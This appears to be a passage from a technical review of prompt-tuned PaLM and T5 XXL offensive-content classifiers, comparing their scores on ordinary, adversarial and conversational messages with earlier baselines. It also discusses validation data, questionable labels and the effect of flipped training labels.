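| Model | Labelled examples | Ordinary messages | Adversarial messages | Replies in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, no training | 6 or 12 | 89 | 67 | 56 |
| T5 XXL, prompt-tuned | 80 | 18 | 18 | 19 |
| T5 XXL, prompt-tuned | 2,000 | 90 | 91 | 48 |
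| PaLM, prompt-tuned | 80 | 87 | 77 | 71 |
| PaLM, prompt-tuned | 2,000 | 95 | 91 | 81 |

With 80 examples, PaLM scored above A3's 67.6 on the adversarial messages and above the best 2019 classifier's 66.4 on replies in conversation. It did much better with 2,000 examples, about 1,000 of them offensive, although A3 had trained on 2,400 adversarial messages. With 80 examples, T5 XXL scored about what it would get by flagging every message, so it had learned almost nothing. It needed far more examples than PaLM, and even 2,000 were not enough for good results on the conversational replies.

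Mozes and colleagues say that 80 examples are enough to match or beat the previous state of the art, but on the adversarial messages they compare against the 2019 score of 67. By 2020, Xu and colleagues had reached 80.4 and 85.9 on those messages with networks about a hundredth of PaLM's size or smaller. PaLM falls short of both scores with 80 examples, but with 2,000 it beats them and ties with Xu's larger network on the ordinary messages.

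The comparison is not exact, because each 2020 classifier had to handle several kinds of text, while PaLM used vectors trained separately for each test. The 2020 classifiers also had far more training data. Using a large model reduced the need for examples, but on the human–bot conversations PaLM scored 70 with 2,000 examples, well below the 80.8 of the classifier trained on 69,274 utterances from the same collection.

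The figure of 80 also leaves out 500 labelled examples that Mozes and colleagues used to check the vectors after each pass through the training data. They kept the version that did best. Someone starting with no labelled data would need those labels too, or another way to decide when to stop training.

PaLM's scores without training are the best evidence of how hard the messages are. PaLM was not used to select the adversarial messages and was given at most 12 examples from each collection, but it scored 22 points lower on the adversarial messages than on the ordinary ones. PaLM is very different from the BERT classifiers that workers had tried to fool, so the difficulty did not come only from quirks of those classifiers. Unreliable labels could account for part of the gap.

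### Doubtful labels behind the high scores

Another Google paper from 2023, *Gradient-Based Automated Iterative Recovery for Parameter-Efficient Tuning*, gives examples of such labels. It describes a way to find training examples that lead a classifier to make mistakes. For each message the classifier got wrong, the method compares how that message and each training message would change the learned vectors. A training message that would push the vectors in a similar direction probably influenced the mistake.

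Some of the influential messages from the 2019 data had questionable labels. For example, "that sounds like bad coffee" was labeled offensive, while a remark about great memories of sleeping with a cousin was labeled safe. The researchers suggest that some of the apparent mistakes came from such labels and not from a failure to learn the task. They picked these examples because the messages had influenced errors, so the examples don't show how common bad labels are.

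The researchers also measured how much wrong labels can matter in a small training set. With 1,000 training examples, T5 XXL had an average precision of 0.95 on the adversarial test and PaLM had 0.96. When the researchers reversed 30% of the training labels, T5 XXL fell to 0.38 and PaLM to 0.83. Average precision summarises precision across all possible thresholds and can't be compared directly with F1. The 2019 data probably contains far fewer errors, but people who build a classifier from a small set of examples have good reason to check each label.

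The labels also make it harder to interpret the F1 of 91 that both large models reached on the adversarial messages. To score 91, a classifier must flag at least 83% of the messages labelled offensive, even if it raises no false alarms (calculated). If many of those messages are like the remark about coffee, the classifier must have learned to flag some of them too. It might do so by picking up on the attack workers' writing style, since all the safe messages still come from ConvAI2. Mozes and colleagues report agreement between people for some of their other datasets but not for the 2019 messages, so it is unclear what a careful human reader would score.

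The 2023 scores are also too old to show how well current language models would do. The messages and their labels have been public since 2019, so a current model may have been trained on them, and a high score could partly reflect memorization.
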